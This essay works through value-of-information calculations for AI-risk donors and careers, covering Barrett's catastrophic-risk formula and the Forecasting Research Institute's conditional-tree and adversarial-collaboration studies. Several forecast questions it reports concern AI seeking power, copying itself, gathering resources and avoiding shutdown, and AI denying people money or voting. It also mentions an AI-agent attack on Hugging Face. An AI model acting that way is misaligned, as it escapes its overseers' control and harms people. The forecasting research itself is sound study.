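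Studying a link with less spread can be worth more than studying the link with the most. Suppose the project's estimated value is 20 and the donor's alternative is worth 15. There is a 90% chance that the project's effect is 20% smaller than estimated, making it worth 16, and a 10% chance that the effect is 2.8 times as large, making it worth 56. The donor is also unsure whether somebody else would do the work anyway. Learning this would, with even odds, either cut the estimate by 30%, to 14, or raise it by 30%, to 26. The first uncertainty has twice the standard deviation of the second, but resolving it is worth nothing because the donor would choose the project at either 16 or 56. Resolving the second is worth 0.5, because half the time the donor would switch from a project worth 14 to the alternative worth 15.

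Judging links one at a time can also undervalue research. Suppose two links are each equally likely to be 20% too high or 20% too low, independently. Learning about only one of them would put the project's value at 16 or 24. Both are above the alternative's 15, so neither link is worth studying alone. But if both links are too high, the project is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 20 = 12.8 and the donor should switch. That happens a quarter of the time, so learning about both is worth 0.25 × (15 − 12.8) = 0.55.

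The most useful study may be about the donor's alternative to the AI project, rather than about AI. If the alternative is equally likely to be worth 5 or 25, learning its true value is worth 2.5, because half the time the donor would switch to it and gain 5.

### Paying for it in money and time

If the good done is proportional to the money spent, a donor can work out what share of the budget a study is worth. The 80% study raises the expected result from 20 to 26.2, so it is worth buying if it costs less than about 24% of the budget. That is about $240,000 for a donor with $1 million and $24 million for a foundation with $100 million facing the same choice. It makes sense for large funders to do this research and publish it, because small donors could rarely justify the cost but can use the results for free.

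People choosing a career have a stronger case for investigating first than the small donor does. A month of investigation takes up about 0.2% of a 40-year career, and with the numbers in this example it is worthwhile if it gives the right answer at least 59% of the time. Even for Hazem's student, who expected to work for only 3.6 years before AGI arrived, the threshold is 60%. This supports Salamon's complaint about people who commit years to a profession without doing basic research.

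Waiting has a cost of its own. If a year's delay makes the AI project lose a fraction *d* of its value and leaves the alternative unaffected, the expected result with the 80% study is

16 × (1 − d) + 10.2.

This exceeds 20 as long as *d* is below about 39%. If there is a 10% chance that AI arrives during the year and makes the project useless, the study is worth 4.6. If the chance is 50%, waiting is 1.8 worse than funding the project immediately. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028. At least for a project that could deliver quickly if it started now, a study that lasts until then would be just worth the wait at 35%, but not above about 39%. A donor who expects AI in the 2040s has much more time to investigate.

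A pilot grant may avoid much of the loss. Suppose a fifth of the budget pays for a small version of the project, and its results are as informative as the 80% study. The pilot is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the remaining money is worth 0.8 × 26.2, or about 21, for a total of about 25. An outside study at the same price would yield only the 21. The pilot's results can change the donor's choice only if the pilot could fail and the donor would stop funding the project if it did.

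### Barrett's method

These calculations need a common unit for all the options. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) gives a formula for global catastrophic risks (GCRs), the risks of events that could severely damage or destroy civilisation worldwide. The formula measures each option by how much it lowers the probability of such an event per dollar.

Barrett avoids putting a price on lives partly because published values for preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. He also doubts that the value of a statistical life is suited to losses on that scale. If every event above some threshold counts as an equal loss, people can compare two ways of preventing such an event without agreeing on the size of the loss, because it cancels out.

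His rule is to choose the combination of research and protection that lowers the annual probability most per dollar. Research is worth paying for up to the point where its cost makes the whole package no better a buy than the best option without research. Let *c* be the cost of the best option, Δ its reduction in probability, and *w* the most that research is worth. At that point

Δ before ÷ c before = Δ after ÷ (c after + w),

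which gives

w = c before × (Δ after ÷ Δ before) − c after.

"Before" and "after" refer to the option that looks best before the research and the one that looks best after it. Suppose the best option now costs $100 million and lowers the probability by 1 in 10,000, and research would reveal another that costs $120 million and lowers it by 2 in 10,000. Then *w* is 100 × 2 − 120 = $80 million. Spending $80 million on research would bring the total cost of the new option to $200 million, which is twice the old cost for twice the reduction. Nobody knows in advance what the research will reveal, so Barrett averages *w* over thousands of simulated cases.

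To illustrate the method, he compares two protections. One is tracking asteroids and pushing dangerous ones off course, at $250 million a year for 30 years. The other is storing a year's food for all 7 billion people then alive, at 70 cents per person per day. Asteroid tracking helps only against objects that telescopes can easily see. Food helps against those, against dark comets that may go unnoticed until they are on their way here, and against the aftermath of a nuclear war. Barrett assumes that each protection removes somewhere between 10% and 90% of the risks it covers, and he runs the comparison both with and without nuclear war:

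| | Asteroid tracking | Food stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $7.5 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Reduction in annual probability per dollar, with nuclear war | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| The same, without nuclear war | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Chance of being the better buy, with nuclear war | 20% | 80% |
| The same, without nuclear war | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The better project to fund depends on which risks the analysis includes. Someone who studied only asteroids would fund telescopes, but would probably fund food instead if they also considered nuclear war. Barrett estimates that perfect information is worth $2 billion if the analysis includes nuclear war and $400 million if it doesn't.

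The first figure is only five times the second, although research is about 200 times as likely to change the choice. This is because the formula is equivalent to the cost of the option finally chosen multiplied by the proportional gain in cost-effectiveness. When nuclear war is included, research that changes the choice leads to tracking, which costs only $7.5 billion. When nuclear war is excluded, it leads to the $1.8 trillion stockpile, so even a 0.1% chance of changing the choice produces a large average. Barrett ran 10,000 simulated cases, so the $400 million seems to rest on about ten of them, worth some $400 billion each. Another run could give a noticeably different figure.

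Barrett also says that research can be worth paying for even if the best option stays the same. The formula gives a positive *w* when an option turns out more effective than expected. But the option could also turn out less effective, and if the original estimate was right on average, the gains and losses cancel. The usual rule therefore still holds, except where the research changes how much of the option to buy.

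Cost-effectiveness alone can be a poor guide to how much protection to buy. On Barrett's assumptions, the stockpile costs 240 times as much as tracking and lowers the annual probability of catastrophe about 640 times as much. In a case where tracking is the better buy per dollar, buying only tracking would not reduce the danger of nuclear war. Barrett suggests buying the most cost-effective protection first, then the next, until the money runs out or the risk is acceptably low.

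He acknowledges several other limits. The formula leaves out budgets and the timing of decisions, and the model treats the catastrophes as independent unless someone adds the connections by hand. Because there is a single threshold, a disaster that barely meets it counts the same as one that kills everyone. No single authority controls all the spending, since governments, charities and companies each have other aims. The example is only an illustration and leaves out later surveys that often lowered the estimates of asteroid risk.

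The method can help a donor choose between two AI safety projects, but it can't compare an AI project with bed nets, because the two don't prevent the same catastrophe. In the running example, if the 15 stands for another safety project and both cost $1 million, *w* is $1 million × 26.2 ÷ 20 − $1 million, or $310,000 on top of the grant. That is 24% of the $1.31 million total, the same percentage as before.

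### Searching for informative questions

This assumes that the donor knows what to ask. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to find good questions about AI risk by interviewing people. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would raise or lower the probability of a final outcome, with an estimate of how much each would change it. Here the final outcome was that AI reduces the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

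The interviewers spoke to 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance of extinction and then named events, at least 10% likely, that would substantially change that estimate. FRI turned the answers into 75 questions with detailed rules for deciding what had happened. Eight superforecasters, who thought extinction unlikely, spent about a minute on each question. Thirteen questions passed this filter, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts, who were much more worried, each answered a few of these, chosen at random.

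FRI calls its score the "value of information", but it measures how much an answer would change someone's beliefs, not how much it would improve a decision. Call the final outcome U and the event in the question C. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%. The score is the share of this uncertainty that an answer would remove on average:

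score = 1 − [P(C) × H(P(U given C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))] ÷ H(P(U)).

An event gets a low score if it is nearly impossible or if it would barely change the forecast. One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance, and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be denying large numbers of people access to money, voting, housing or work. The superforecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if that happened and lower it to 0.05% if it didn't. Those numbers give a score of 25%, which means that learning whether the event happens would on average remove a quarter of this person's uncertainty about extinction.

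These are the average scores for the questions that did best in either group:

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't reduce the danger | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems deny many people access to money, voting, housing or work | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
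| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| AI investment is high, safety looks very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters gave more weight to evidence of actual harm, while the experts cared more about whether anyone had solved the technical problem of alignment. If no aligned system existed by 2070, the experts would on average become more worried and the superforecasters less worried, perhaps because the superforecasters would conclude that nobody had built a general AI.

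These rankings are fragile. The superforecaster who scored 25% accounted for most of the group's 3.6% average on that question, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Only four to six experts answered each question, and none of the differences between scores within a group was statistically significant. The filter wasn't reliable for the experts either, since a question that FRI had picked at random from the low-scoring ones ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions.

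The better-supported finding is that questions from the interviews were more informative than popular ones. McCaslin and colleagues compared them with ten AI questions that had drawn many participants on two forecasting platforms. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the eight superforecasters as the popular ones (p = 0.025). A well-known bet on whether a computer can pass the Turing test by 2029, which people often treat as a milestone, scored only 0.27%.

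Seven superforecasters also considered four of the leading questions together. They started from an average extinction risk of 0.94%, because two of them had raised their estimates since the main survey. If all four bad events happened, they would multiply that risk by 10.7, to about 10%, which is still below the experts' initial estimate of 17%.

### How little opinions moved

FRI had already studied whether the two sides could resolve their differences by talking. In April and May 2023 it ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration, meaning joint work between people who disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, while the concerned group were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project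 and the median concerned participant 31. They read, held video calls and looked for "cruxes", the near-term events that would do most to change their minds. At the end, the sceptics' estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%.

The sceptics had started with a median estimate of 0.10% and the concerned group with 25%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so even that small convergence wasn't all due to argument. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

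One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Sceptics wanted to see such abilities demonstrated before they believed theoretical arguments, and concerned participants would be reassured if years passed and the abilities did not appear. Near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, although people discuss them constantly.

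Both sides thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow and when. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But the sceptics still gave a 30% chance of some severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, compared with 40% in the concerned group. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed, which no observation by 2030 is likely to settle.

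In FRI's 2022 tournament, neither side materially changed the other's views either, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Researchers in other fields seem somewhat more flexible. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, in which about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars could often run an experiment together, which isn't possible for questions about human extinction.

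Forecasters can still answer the top questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which runs until 2100, has ten questions about extinction, four of the best indicators, and how each indicator would change the estimate. McCaslin and colleagues expect questions to start resolving in 2030, when researchers could check whether people change their minds as much as they predicted. Some answers may come earlier, but they may not be clear. For example, the power-seeking question lists hacking among the behaviours that count, which covers the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. But the question also requires developers to try to disable or destroy an AI that cost more than $5 million, and people could disagree about whether stopping a test run is enough.

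### Informative or useful

An answer can change beliefs a great deal and still be worthless for a decision. By FRI's measure, the 80% study of tractability removes about 25% of the donor's uncertainty, whatever the alternative is worth. The study is worth 6.2 when the alternative is worth 15, but it would be worth nothing if the alternative were worth only 5, because the donor would then fund the project even after a negative result.

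Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of a good crux, which show how much a crux depends on the person. A concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would lower that to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. A sceptic puts the risk at 1%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would raise that to 3.4%, and its absence would lower it to 0.4%. The sceptic's question scores about 9% and the concerned participant's about 5%.

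Suppose the AI project's value is proportional to the risk and is 20 at a risk of 25%, while the alternative is worth 15. If the answer lowered the concerned participant's risk estimate to 6.2%, the project would be worth only 5 and they would switch to the alternative. That has a 20% chance of happening, so the answer is worth 0.2 × (15 − 5) = 2 to them. The sceptic values the project at 0.8 now and at most 2.7 after the answer to their question, so they would choose the alternative either way. That answer is worth nothing to them in this choice, even though their question is more informative.

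The same is true of arguments between the camps. One sceptic in the collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". For anyone who agrees, learning which number is right wouldn't change the policy. It could still matter to a donor dividing money between AI and other causes, where a factor of 25 is usually decisive.

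These questions are also less useful if their answers come late. If the concerned participant's question resolves only in 2030, waiting for the answer makes sense only if the delay reduces the project's value by less than about 11%. Such a small loss is very unlikely for someone who expects AI within a few years. A donor in that position would do better to ask what they could learn in the next month that would change their decision, such as whether another funder is about to pay for the project.
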